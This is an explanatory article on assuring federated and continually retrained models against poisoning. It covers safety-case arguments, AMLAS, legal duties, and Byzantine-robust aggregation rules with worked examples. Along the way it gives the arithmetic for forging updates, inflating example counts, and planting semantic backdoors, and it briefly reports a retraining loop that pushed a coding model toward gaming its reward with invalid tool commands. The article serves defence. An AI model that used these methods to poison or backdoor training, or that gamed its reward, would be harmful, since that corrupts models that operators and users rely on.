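# Assuring federated and continually retrained models against poisoning

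## How models keep learning after deployment, and how poisoning enters

For most machine-learning models, a developer collects data, trains and tests the model, and releases it, and the model then stays the same until someone builds the next one. Some models keep learning while they are in service. A phone keyboard can improve its next-word suggestions from what people type, and a coding assistant can learn from whether programmers keep the code it wrote. This helps the model keep up with its users, but it also means that people whom the operator does not control supply part of the training data. Some of them may supply harmful data on purpose, which security researchers call poisoning.

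Federated learning is the best-known way to learn from data that stays with its owners. A client (a device or an institution) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a server. The server combines the results from many clients into one shared model and never receives the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the technique and introduced its basic algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

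### From a gradient to an update

A model is a list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on some examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly. Changing each parameter by a small amount opposite in sign to its gradient entry lowers the loss.

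A toy model for a film app has one parameter, w, and predicts a score of w for every user. The loss for a user who gives a score of y is (w − y)², and its gradient is 2(w − y). If w is 2 and the user gives a 3, the gradient is −2. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 2.2. A second step on the same score moves it to 2.36.

The update is the client's final parameters minus its starting parameters, so here it is +0.2 after one step and +0.36 after two. For a real model, the update is a long vector with one entry per parameter. One of the small digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained has 1,663,370 parameters.

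### One round of federated averaging

A round begins when the server samples a cohort, the clients that will take part this time. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends the cohort the current model, each client trains it on local data, and the server collects the updates and averages them, giving more weight to clients with more data:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

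Here wₜ is the shared model at the start of round t, Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples that client holds, and n is the total for the cohort, since only the cohort reports. McMahan and colleagues write the step as an average of the clients' finished models, which is equivalent, but they print the sum over all clients. The aggregation rule is the function that turns many updates into one change, in this case a weighted average.

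Ten clients, each with 100 examples, train the film model from w = 2. Nine are honest and send updates of 0.20, 0.18, 0.22, 0.19, 0.21, 0.20, 0.17, 0.23 and 0.20, which add up to 1.80. If the tenth is also honest and sends 0.20, the average is 0.20 and the new w is 2.20.

Suppose instead that the tenth client belongs to an attacker who wants the average to be −5. The attacker sends 10 × (−5) − 1.80 = −51.80, where 1.80 is the honest clients' total. The ten numbers add up to −50, the average is −5, and the new model predicts a score of −3 on a scale that starts at 0. For any other target T, the attacker sends 10T − 1.80. A rough guess at the honest total is enough, because averaging divides the error by ten. If the model has a million parameters, the attacker repeats the calculation for each one. This is why *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes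 the mean as open to arbitrary manipulation by a single compromised participant.

An attacker can also increase its weight by overstating its example count nₖ, which the server cannot directly check because it never sees the data. If the attacker claims 9,100 examples and the others claim 100 each, its weight rises from 10% to 91%, and an update of about −5.5 has the same effect as the earlier update of −51.80.

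A value of −51.80 is easy to spot beside nine values near 0.20, and many defences start from that observation. Detection is harder in practice because real people and institutions differ, so their honest updates scatter much more widely than these nine. This variation, called heterogeneity, makes a modest forgery harder to distinguish from an honest update. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot inspect individual values.

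### Device fleets, institutions and central retraining

How much one bad client matters depends on who the clients are. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey whose definitions many later papers use, distinguishes cross-device learning, over large numbers of phones and similar devices, from cross-silo learning, among a few organisations. A model can also learn from its users without federation, when the operator collects records of use and retrains centrally. The figures in the first two columns below come from the survey.

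| | Cross-device | Cross-silo | Central retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Phones and other consumer devices | Hospitals, banks, companies | Users of a service |
| How many | Up to 10¹⁰, with 50 to 5,000 per round | Typically 2 to 100 | As many as the service has |
| How often one contributor takes part | Often once per training task | Up to every round | Whenever they use the service |
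| What the operator receives | Updates | Updates | Records of use |

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the usual cross-device example. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every Gboard production language model trained on user data now uses federated learning with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's data can noticeably change the result. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) also lists production systems at Apple and Meta.

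In a large fleet, a single phone has little influence, and the server may never sample it twice. An attacker therefore needs many phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) estimates that an attacker who has to break into each device could realistically compromise at most about 0.01% of them. That figure is an informed judgement based on surveys and conversations with practitioners, not a measurement. For an app with a billion installations, it still means 100,000 phones. If the server samples at random, a cohort of 5,000 would include at least one compromised phone in about 39% of rounds, and a cohort of 50 in about 0.5%.

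The Cancer AI Alliance is a current example of cross-silo learning. Fred Hutch (2026), a member, reported that researchers are testing eight projects on de-identified clinical data from four cancer centers. Dana-Farber, another member, puts the combined pool at over 1 million patients. The drug company Eli Lilly runs a commercial cross-silo system called TuneLab. Buntz (2025) reported in *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* that partner firms run Lilly's models on their own machines and send back only model updates.

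Researchers disagree about how much poisoning matters in federated learning between organisations. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) treats it as the smaller worry, on the ground that organisations are harder to compromise than phones. In simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues, corrupting the data of some institutions had no effect on the shared model, even under plain averaging. For institutions that send forged updates, they rely instead on the argument that contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Avent and colleagues warn that one compromised client in this setting "could have enormous impact". Both views can be right, because a compromise can be unlikely and still do great damage. In a federation of four hospitals, one compromised hospital is an attacker fraction of 25%, and it can take part in every round.

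Composer, a coding model from the makers of the Cursor editor, is an unusually well-documented example of central retraining. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop that collects billions of tokens (chunks of text) from live use, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the updated model. The loop can repeat as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%.

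Their account also shows how sensitive such a loop is even without an attacker. The pipeline at first discarded every example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. The model was therefore not penalized for failures that ended in an invalid command, and training pushed it towards issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting those examples as failures. A user who dishonestly rates or accepts outputs manipulates the same training signal without breaking into any system.

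The federated and central kinds of continual learning overlap. Search engines can update their ranking models continually from clicks, and *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Wang, 2024) studies a form in which the clicks stay on users' devices and only model updates are sent.

### What the attacker wants

Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, and a mild attack can last a long time. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting model that would reach 85% accuracy without interference but reaches 78% to 82% under attack. The operator has never seen the 85% and may assume the lower figure is the best the data allow, while a competitor could profit from the lost accuracy.

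In targeted poisoning, the attacker changes the model's output on chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor is targeted poisoning in which a trigger or feature of the input produces the attacker's chosen output. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a model to classify green cars as birds. The attacker may add a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and label them "bird", so that the model later misclassifies green cars that carry the mark. Or the attacker may train the model to classify every green car as a bird. This second kind, a semantic backdoor, doesn't require the attacker to alter inputs after training, so ordinary users can trigger it by photographing a green car.

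Overall accuracy is nearly useless for detecting either kind of backdoor. If a test set of 10,000 pictures contains five green cars and the model gets all five wrong, its accuracy drops by only 0.05 percentage points.

Targeted and untargeted poisoning can overlap. For example, an attacker can degrade a model for everybody except one group of clients, and this attack looks untargeted to most users and targeted to the rest.

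### Poisoned data and forged updates

The attacker also chooses whether to poison the training data or the update itself. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples on a client, and the client's unmodified software computes an update from them. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the software and can send any vector as the update. Distributed-computing researchers call a client that may send anything, through fault or malice, a Byzantine client.

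The film model illustrates the difference between poisoning data and forging an update. Suppose the app accepts only scores from 0 to 10. From w = 2, one training step gives an update of 0.2 × (y − 2), so any score a user enters produces an update between −0.4 and 1.6. If one of the ten clients poisons its data with zeros, the average falls from 0.20 to 0.14, whereas the forged update took it to −5. The gap narrows if that client holds more data. With 9,100 zeros, and the greater weight they give the client, the average becomes about −0.35 and the model moves the wrong way. Consistent with this, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting how much data each client may contribute is a very effective defence against data poisoning.

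Every data-poisoning attack produces some model update, so it is a special case of model poisoning. But at least for some models, an attacker can also send updates that no possible data would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, although an attacker who forges the update can report 50.

Data poisoning has the advantage of being cheap. The attacker need not defeat a phone's operating system, and so can plausibly reach more phones, perhaps 0.1% of a fleet against 0.01%. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran both attacks at those shares against plain averaging:

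| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

A tenth as many clients did more damage in all three cases. The simulated fleets had between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, so 0.01% is three or four clients at most. The attacks date from 2021. The paper presents the results as reassuring because earlier work had claimed that plain averaging could not converge with even one compromised client. The results may be less reassuring to an operator who would notice a ten-point drop on FEMNIST.

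The attacker's view of the model differs too. An attacker who has broken into a client in the cohort can read the parameters of the model in training, because the client receives them. A data poisoner who has only the app sees the model currently in use on the phone and has to poison the data without seeing the model in training.

### What changes once the model is in service

An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset before training gets one attempt, and the effect may fade as training continues. If a model keeps learning after deployment, the attacker can poison it again whenever the effect weakens.

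The attacker can also see how each attempt went. New versions reach everybody, including the attacker, who can try the backdoor's trigger and adjust the next batch of poison if it fails. At Composer's fastest pace, that allows up to 33 tries a week. Avent and colleagues add that adapting helps only a client that gets to contribute more than once. A single phone in a large fleet may not, though an attacker with many phones can use the results from one to adjust the poison sent from the next. A hospital in a small federation does contribute repeatedly, and so does a regular user of a service that retrains on feedback.

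Each release is also a new model, with different parameters from the one the operator tested before. Google launched dozens of new language models just to move Gboard to private training. The launch process that Avent and colleagues describe includes manual quality checks, a live comparison with the old model and a staged rollout that allows a quick return to it. Cursor runs its test suites before every deployment. These steps catch failures that affect the metrics operators monitor, but a green-car backdoor would not affect those metrics. A clean result for one release also doesn't cover what clients or users have sent in since, so any argument that the model is fit for service has to cover the retraining process as well as the latest model.

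## What an assurance argument must claim for a model that keeps changing

An assurance argument is a structured case that a stated claim about a system is true. The best-known form is the safety case, in which the operator argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe how they spread to oil platforms, railways and, after the Grenfell Tower fire, high-rise housing. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence that the approach works, and add that industries adopt it mainly because it looks sensible.

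A claim is a statement about the system that could be true or false. A premise is a claim that supports another claim. Evidence is whatever supports a premise directly, such as a test result, a proof or a log. A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if true, would undermine a step of the argument.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. Suppose a company claims that its plant-identification app warns users about hemlock, and its evidence is that the app passed a test on 100 photographs of hemlock. A user's photograph of hemlock that the app called harmless is a rebutting defeater. If the company finds that the 100 test photographs were also in the training data, that is an undercutting defeater, because the app may still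 recognise hemlock but the test is no longer good evidence that it does.

### An invented example

The plant app and its numbers are invented. The company has 100,000 registered phones, which are its clients. Users photograph plants and correct the app's mistakes, and the phones train on the corrected pictures. Each day the server samples 100 phones at random for one training round. Each week the company tests the current model on 10,000 photographs. If the model passes, the company promotes it, meaning it replaces the model in service. An attacker controls 5% of the phones, or 5,000, and wants the app to call hemlock harmless.

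On average, each cohort includes five of the attacker's phones, and about 35 contribute between one release and the next. Each phone takes part about once in 1,000 days, but at least one of the attacker's is present in 99.4% of rounds. The number varies by chance, and ten or more turn up in about 2.8% of rounds. If the aggregation rule tolerated only nine bad phones in 100, the attacker would exceed that limit about ten times a year, but would exceed a limit of 19 in fewer than one year in 20,000.

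The 5% figure is deliberately high. It is 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for an attacker who has to break into each phone, but it is more plausible if the attacker can register fake phones (a Sybil attack).

### A claim precise enough to be false

"The model is robust to poisoning" is too vague to test. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, offers a more exact form. The developer states assumptions about the input (A), guarantees about the output (G) and an acceptance threshold (AC), and then claims that

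P(output meets G, given that input meets A) ≥ AC

For the plant app, A might be that the photograph is in focus and shows one of 2,000 listed species, G might be that the app names the right species, and AC might be 90%. The company can't test every possible photograph, so it estimates the probability from a sample. Burton stresses that the sample has to reflect the inputs the system will receive in use.

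This form handles accidental errors better than deliberate ones, because the probability is an average over the photographs that users normally take. Like the green-car backdoor, a model that calls every hemlock plant harmless could still meet the threshold. The company therefore needs a separate guarantee for each group of inputs on which failure would be serious. It also needs to state how large an attacker the claim covers. A top claim for the app could be:

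> If an attacker controls at most 5,000 of the 100,000 registered phones, then in any year there is at most a 1% chance that the company promotes a model that
>
> - is at least 2 percentage points less accurate at identifying plants than a model trained the same way without the attacker, or
> - labels as harmless more than 5% of photographs of any one of 30 listed poisonous plants.

A model that the company catches and withholds does not violate this claim. The company could test the claim by hiring people to play the attacker with 5,000 phones. If within a month they got the company to promote a model that called half of all hemlock photographs harmless, the claim would almost certainly be false.

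The guarantee about poisonous plants is fairly easy to check, since the company can collect photographs of 30 species. The guarantee about overall accuracy is harder to check, because it compares the release with a model that nobody trained. The company can only estimate the difference in accuracy, for example by simulating attacks on data it holds.

Even this claim does not cover an attacker with 6,000 phones, or a poisonous plant that is not on the list. The company also has to decide whether "photographs" includes ones the attacker has staged. A backdoor might work only when a blue coin lies beside the hemlock, and the company cannot list every such trigger in advance.

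### The premises

The attacker can influence what a user sees only if the attacker's phones enter a cohort, their updates move the aggregate, the shifted aggregate changes how the app labels plants, and the resulting model passes the release test. The company can try to limit the damage at each of these steps.

Robust aggregation rules limit bias, which is the distance between the aggregate and the average of the honest updates. Their proofs generally assume that the attacker controls a limited share of the cohort and that the honest updates are reasonably similar. They also apply only if the server runs the rule they cover. Some defences compare updates with a small trusted dataset, which must be clean, as must the release test. The company also needs accurate records of which data and code produced the model it tested.

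| Premise | Evidence it needs | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's share is bounded | Identity checks, attestation (cryptographic evidence of what a phone is running) and a calculation of how many bad phones can enter one cohort | One person has registered 8,000 phones under different names |
| Honest updates resemble each other | Measurements of updates from phones that the company knows to be honest | Users in Norway and Australia photograph different plants |
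| The aggregation rule that runs is the one analysed | Code review, and logs that tie each round to the code that ran | The proof gives phones equal weight, but the server weights them by the example counts they report |
| Bounded bias means bounded harm | Simulated attacks that use up the whole permitted bias | A small bias, all of it aimed at hemlock, changes the label |
| Trusted data are clean | Independent checks of a random sample, and a list of who could edit the data | A contractor took the hemlock photographs from a public website |
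| Records of data and models are true | Digital signatures, and a successful rebuild of a release from its records | An administrator can rewrite the logs |
| Release tests catch what remains | Trials in which testers plant backdoors and count how many the tests stop | The attacker has worked out which photographs are in the test |

The step from bias to harm is easy to overlook. Suppose the app detected hemlock with a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the photograph by a parameter, adds up the results and warns the user if the total is above 0. If the attacker shifts the parameters by a vector of length B, the total for a photograph x changes by at most B × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector. With B = 0.1 and ‖x‖ = 10, the total can change by up to 1, which is enough to remove the warning from a hemlock photograph whose total was 0.8.

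The attacker gets the full effect only by pointing the shift directly against that photograph. With a million parameters, a shift of the same length in a random direction would typically move the total by about 0.001. A proof that limits only the length of the bias treats these two shifts as equal, although one is about a thousand times more harmful to that photograph. Any bias that honest updates don't correct can also build up over the seven rounds between releases.

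Small doubts about the premises add up too. If the company is 95% sure of each of the seven, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. This slightly overstates the problem, because the release tests might still stop a bad model if, say, the attacker had more phones than the company assumed. But some premises could fail together. For example, an administrator who can replace the aggregation code may also be able to alter the logs. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence from defeaters as a research topic, and expect many cases to rely on qualitative judgement instead.

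### How AMLAS argues for a trained model

At the University of York, researchers have developed a method for building a safety case around a trained model, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a car that has to recognise stop signs. The developer works through six stages and fills in an argument template at each one:

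1. **Scope.** The developer derives safety requirements from the car's needs. One is that the model must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
2. **Requirements for the model.** The developer turns these into measurable targets. Here the target is a mean average precision (a standard score for object detectors) of at least 0.90, which must also hold in rain, fog and glare.
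3. **Data.** The developer argues that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Training.** The developer records and justifies the choices that led to the model, and tests it on internal data.
5. **Verification.** The developer shows that the model meets the targets on data that were independent of its development.
6. **Deployment.** The developer tests the model on the car's own hardware and monitors it in use.

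The data stage shows why this method does not transfer directly to federated learning. In the example, the photographs come from Germany, so the developer looks through them and removes signs that British roads don't have. The developer also trains the labellers and checks a random sample of their work. In the plant app the photographs stay on the phones, so the company can do none of this. The labelling checks are also designed for honest mistakes, whereas an attacker mislabels pictures deliberately.

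The rule that verification data must be independent of development is still useful, and for the plant app the data must be independent of the phones as well. Paterson and colleagues also apply the deployment stage to every later update. But they designed AMLAS mainly for offline supervised learning and leave continuous assurance over a system's life to future work.

### What retraining does to the argument

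A safety case built this way covers one particular model. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, point out that the case may no longer hold after retraining, because the developer may not be able to predict how even a small change in the data will affect the model. They write that current practice would therefore require a full new assessment. That means 52 assessments a year for the plant app, and it would mean 33 a week for a service like Composer at its fastest pace.

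Retraining would invalidate the test results and the evidence about the data. The list of 30 poisonous plants and the permitted error rates would still be valid, as would the review of the aggregation code if nobody had changed it.

Picardi and colleagues propose "transfer assurance", in which the developer keeps the parts of the case that still hold and reassesses the rest. It has three stages. During initial development, the developer reviews the assumptions in the safety case and builds monitors for the conditions that would invalidate them. For example, if a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, a monitor should detect other voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developer wants to change the model, people assess how the change affects the case. They may restrict how the system is used instead of retraining it. If they do retrain, they try to freeze large parts of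 the network so that they only have to reassess the parts that changed.

The plant company could build monitors from the seven premises. A surge in new registrations would prompt a review of the attacker's share, and a growing spread among updates would prompt a review of how similar honest phones are. A careful attacker would try to avoid triggering either review. Freezing is also awkward here because ordinary federated averaging can change every parameter in every round, so the company would have to choose in advance which layers the phones may train. This would limit what the attacker could change. Picardi and colleagues consider only offline retraining and say they do not yet have a strategy for partially assuring models that learn incrementally.

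In the Adelard templates, Bloomfield and colleagues treat change more broadly and divide the argument into three claims: that the agreed changes are adequate, that the operator implements and deploys them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. They ask the operator to weigh the risk of updating against the risk of not updating, since an old model may have a critical flaw. They expect tests after retraining that show the new version performs as well as the old one. They also suggest releasing it in stages, which can put several versions in service at once.

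For a model with frequent releases, the claim about infrastructure is the most valuable, because the company can argue for the pipeline once and update that argument only when the pipeline changes. Each week it then needs fresh evidence only for what has changed, mainly the test results and the checks on who contributed. One defeater that Bloomfield and colleagues list is that changes may come too often for the framework to capture. They suggest addressing this with continuous monitoring and limits on how far parameters may move.

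Testing each release only against the previous one could let an attacker reduce accuracy a little at a time. If each release can be 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the one before and still pass, the loss could reach 10.4 points after 52 releases, more than five times what the top claim allows. Also comparing each release with a fixed older model would expose this drift, although some loss against the older model could come from real changes in what people photograph.

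### Legal duties on systems that learn

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. Two of these requirements, both in *Article 15*, bear on continual learning. One applies to high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. In the plant app, this could happen if users accepted a wrong label and the phones then trained on it. The duty covers such errors whether or not anyone intended them.

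The other duty is to make high-risk systems resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act uses "model poisoning" for tampering with pre-trained components, which is narrower than its usual meaning in federated learning. A forged update from a phone does not fit that description well, though the general duty to resist interference probably covers it. It is less clear whether a hospital that poisons a federation it belongs to counts as an unauthorised third party. Article 15 sets no figure for the attacker's share or the permitted error, so providers have to choose their own.

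These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. The law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices.

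The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some updates to a medical device in advance. Under a 2022 change to federal law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to market the device. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices divides the plan into a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for carrying them out, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without a new application for each.

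An authorised plan for retraining resembles a standing argument for the pipeline, with the tests and thresholds fixed before the next model is trained. How much it helps against poisoning depends on what the protocol tests. If the protocol tested only overall accuracy, a manufacturer could follow the plan exactly and still release a model with a backdoor.

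## What Byzantine-robust aggregation guarantees

The plant company's argument needs an aggregation rule that limits bias. Plain averaging does not, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that neither does any other rule that adds up the updates with fixed, non-zero weights. A robust rule therefore has to sort the updates, choose among them or discard some.

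### Four rules on five updates

Five clients train a model with two parameters. The honest clients A, B, C and D send the updates (1, 4), (2, 4), (3, 2) and (6, 2), whose average is (3, 3). Client E belongs to an attacker and sends (20, −10). The plain average of all five is (6.4, 0.4), a bias of 4.28 from the honest average. The server is meant to tolerate f Byzantine clients out of n, and here f = 1 and n = 5.

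For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The first parameter has the values 1, 2, 3, 6 and 20, and the second has −10, 2, 2, 4 and 4. The result is (3, 2), with a bias of 1.

To compute the trimmed mean, the server drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. That leaves 2, 3 and 6 for the first parameter and 2, 2 and 4 for the second, so the result is (3.67, 2.67) and the bias is 0.75. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses both rules for training across many machines.

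Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues invented, compares whole updates. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others (two in this case). It then uses only the update with the lowest score. The scores are 9 for A, 6 for B, 13 for C, 29 for D and 773 for E, so the server picks B, and the bias is 1.41.

The server counts only the nearest updates in each score because two attackers could exploit a score that counted them all. One would send a huge update to drag the group's centre far away, and the other would send exactly that centre and get the best score.

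Multi-Krum uses the same scores but averages the m updates that score best. With m = 4, the server averages A, B, C and D and recovers (3, 3) exactly.

An attacker who knows the rule can do better with a less conspicuous update, such as (0, 5):

| Rule | Bias when E sends (20, −10) | Bias when E sends (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.28 | 0.72 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.75 | 1.05 |
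| Krum | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | 0 | 1.68 |

When the attacker sends (0, 5), the plain average is the most accurate of the five rules. Multi-Krum now keeps the attacker's update and discards the one from D, an honest client with unusual data. Robust rules limit the worst case but can be less accurate than averaging when the attack is mild.

### A common measure of robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a measure called (f, κ)-robustness, which many later papers use. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

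‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (1/(n − f)) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average of the updates in S and the sum runs over S. In words, the squared bias is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. The inequality has to hold for every set S because the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

In the example, the variance of the honest updates is 4.5 and the proven κ for the trimmed mean is 2.67, so the squared bias is at most 12 and the bias is at most 3.46, whatever E sends.

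No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose there are ten clients and f = 2, and eight clients send 0 while two send 1. If the two 1s come from attackers, the honest updates have a variance of 0, so the rule must return 0. But the attackers might instead be two of the clients that sent 0. The honest updates are then six 0s and two 1s, with an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so the rule again returns 0. Its squared error relative to the honest average is 0.0625, which is a third of the variance and matches the bound f/(n − 2f) = 2/6.

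This limit comes from differences between clients' data. The server may be unable to tell two attackers from two honest clients with unusual data, even with more computing power or a better aggregation rule.

The next table shows the best proven value of κ for each rule, for cohorts of 100. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists the formulas for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum with mixing. The other two upper bounds come from *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026). The Krum and Multi-Krum entries are for a variant that scores each update against the n − f closest updates, including itself.

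| Rule | Proven upper bound on κ | f = 1, n = 100 | f = 10, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)² / (n − 2f)² | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f) / (n − 2f)² | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Krum | 5.83(n − f) / (n − 2f) | 5.89 | 6.56 |
| Krum after mixing | 56f / (n − 2f) | 0.57 | 7.00 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))² / (n − 2f) | 1.33 | 2.62 |
| Minimum for any rule | f / (n − 2f) | 0.01 | 0.13 |

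### Mixing and Multi-Krum

Krum's κ stays high even with only one attacker. This is a real weakness, not the result of a loose proof, because the server returns a single client's update. If the honest clients split into two equal groups with different updates, any one update misses their average, however few attackers there are. Bareilles and colleagues used this kind of split to prove that Krum's κ is at least 0.98 with one attacker among 100 clients, almost 100 times the minimum for any rule.

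Allouah and colleagues fix this with a step called nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. There are n − f honest updates, so none of an honest update's neighbours is farther from it than the farthest honest update. At most f malicious updates can enter its average, and only if they are within that distance. Averaging also brings the honest updates closer together.

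When E sends (0, 5), mixing turns A, B and E into (1.5, 3.75) and turns C and D into (3, 3). Krum then picks (1.5, 3.75), and its bias falls from 2.24 to 1.68.

In general, mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most (8f/(n − f)) × (κ + 1). For Krum, this gives at most 56f/(n − 2f), which is proportional to the minimum for any rule. But the factor of 56 is large enough that, with ten attackers in 100, the proven bound for Krum is slightly worse with mixing than without it.

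Experiments are more favourable to mixing than the bounds are. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on 17 clients with very different data, four of them Byzantine, and ran five attacks against each rule. Krum's accuracy under the worst attack was 10%, no better than guessing, and mixing raised it to 70%. Without attackers, training reached 98%. Yet for the same numbers of clients, mixing worsens Krum's proven bound on κ from about 8 to about 25, so the bound is a poor guide to which rule will give the more accurate model. Mixing also raised the trimmed mean's accuracy from 27% to 79%, although its κ was already of the right order. The open-source library described in *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) includes mixing as an optional first step.

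Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, but until February 2026 nobody had proved it robust. Bareilles and colleagues proved it for every m up to n − f, and their upper bound on κ is lowest at m = n − f. They also proved that κ is at least 4f/(n − 2f) at this setting when n > 3f. With ten attackers in 100 and m = n − f, Multi-Krum's κ therefore lies between 0.5 and 2.62. Krum's lies between 1.20 and 6.56.

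These ranges overlap, so the result does not show that Multi-Krum has the better worst case. It also does not show whether Multi-Krum's κ shrinks in proportion to the attackers' share, because the upper bound on κ approaches 1 rather than 0 as that share falls.

### Why a million parameters change the picture

The median and trimmed mean handle each parameter separately, and an attacker can exploit this by shifting every parameter slightly. Suppose the model has a million parameters and, for each one, the updates of 90 honest clients scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Ten attackers send 1 for every parameter. No single value looks odd, and each attacker's update has a length of 1,000, about the same as a typical honest update. But together they raise the plain average by 0.1 in every parameter, a total shift of length 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100.

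The attackers do stand out in one direction, the one in which all parameters rise together. Measured along it, honest updates lie within a few units of 0 and the attackers' updates lie at 1,000. Iterative filtering looks for such directions. An early version appears in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). The server repeats these steps:

1. It computes the average of the updates and their covariance matrix, which records how the parameters vary together.
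2. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is no greater than honest updates could produce, it returns the average and stops.
4. Otherwise, it removes the updates that lie farthest out in that direction, or gives them less weight, and starts again.

The stopping rule limits how far malicious updates can move the average. If a fraction ε of the updates sits at a distance D from the others in some direction, it moves the average by εD and adds roughly εD² to the variance in that direction. The updates pass the check only if εD² isn't much more than σ², the greatest variance of the honest updates in any direction. D can therefore be at most about σ/√ε, and the average can move by at most about σ√ε.

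An attacker can also push each parameter by about σ√ε under the median or trimmed mean. Over d parameters, those pushes combine into a bias of about σ√(εd). *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) calls rules with this kind of bound weak, and rules whose bound does not grow with d strong. With ε = 0.1, σ = 1 and a million parameters, the weak bound is about 316 and the strong bound about 0.32, ignoring constants and logarithms.

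The trimmed mean's bias can grow with d even though the formula for its κ has no d in it, because κ multiplies the total variance, summed over all the parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that this total can be d times the greatest variance in any one direction. Here the total is a million, so with κ = 0.84 the bias could be as large as 919, almost the length of a typical honest update.

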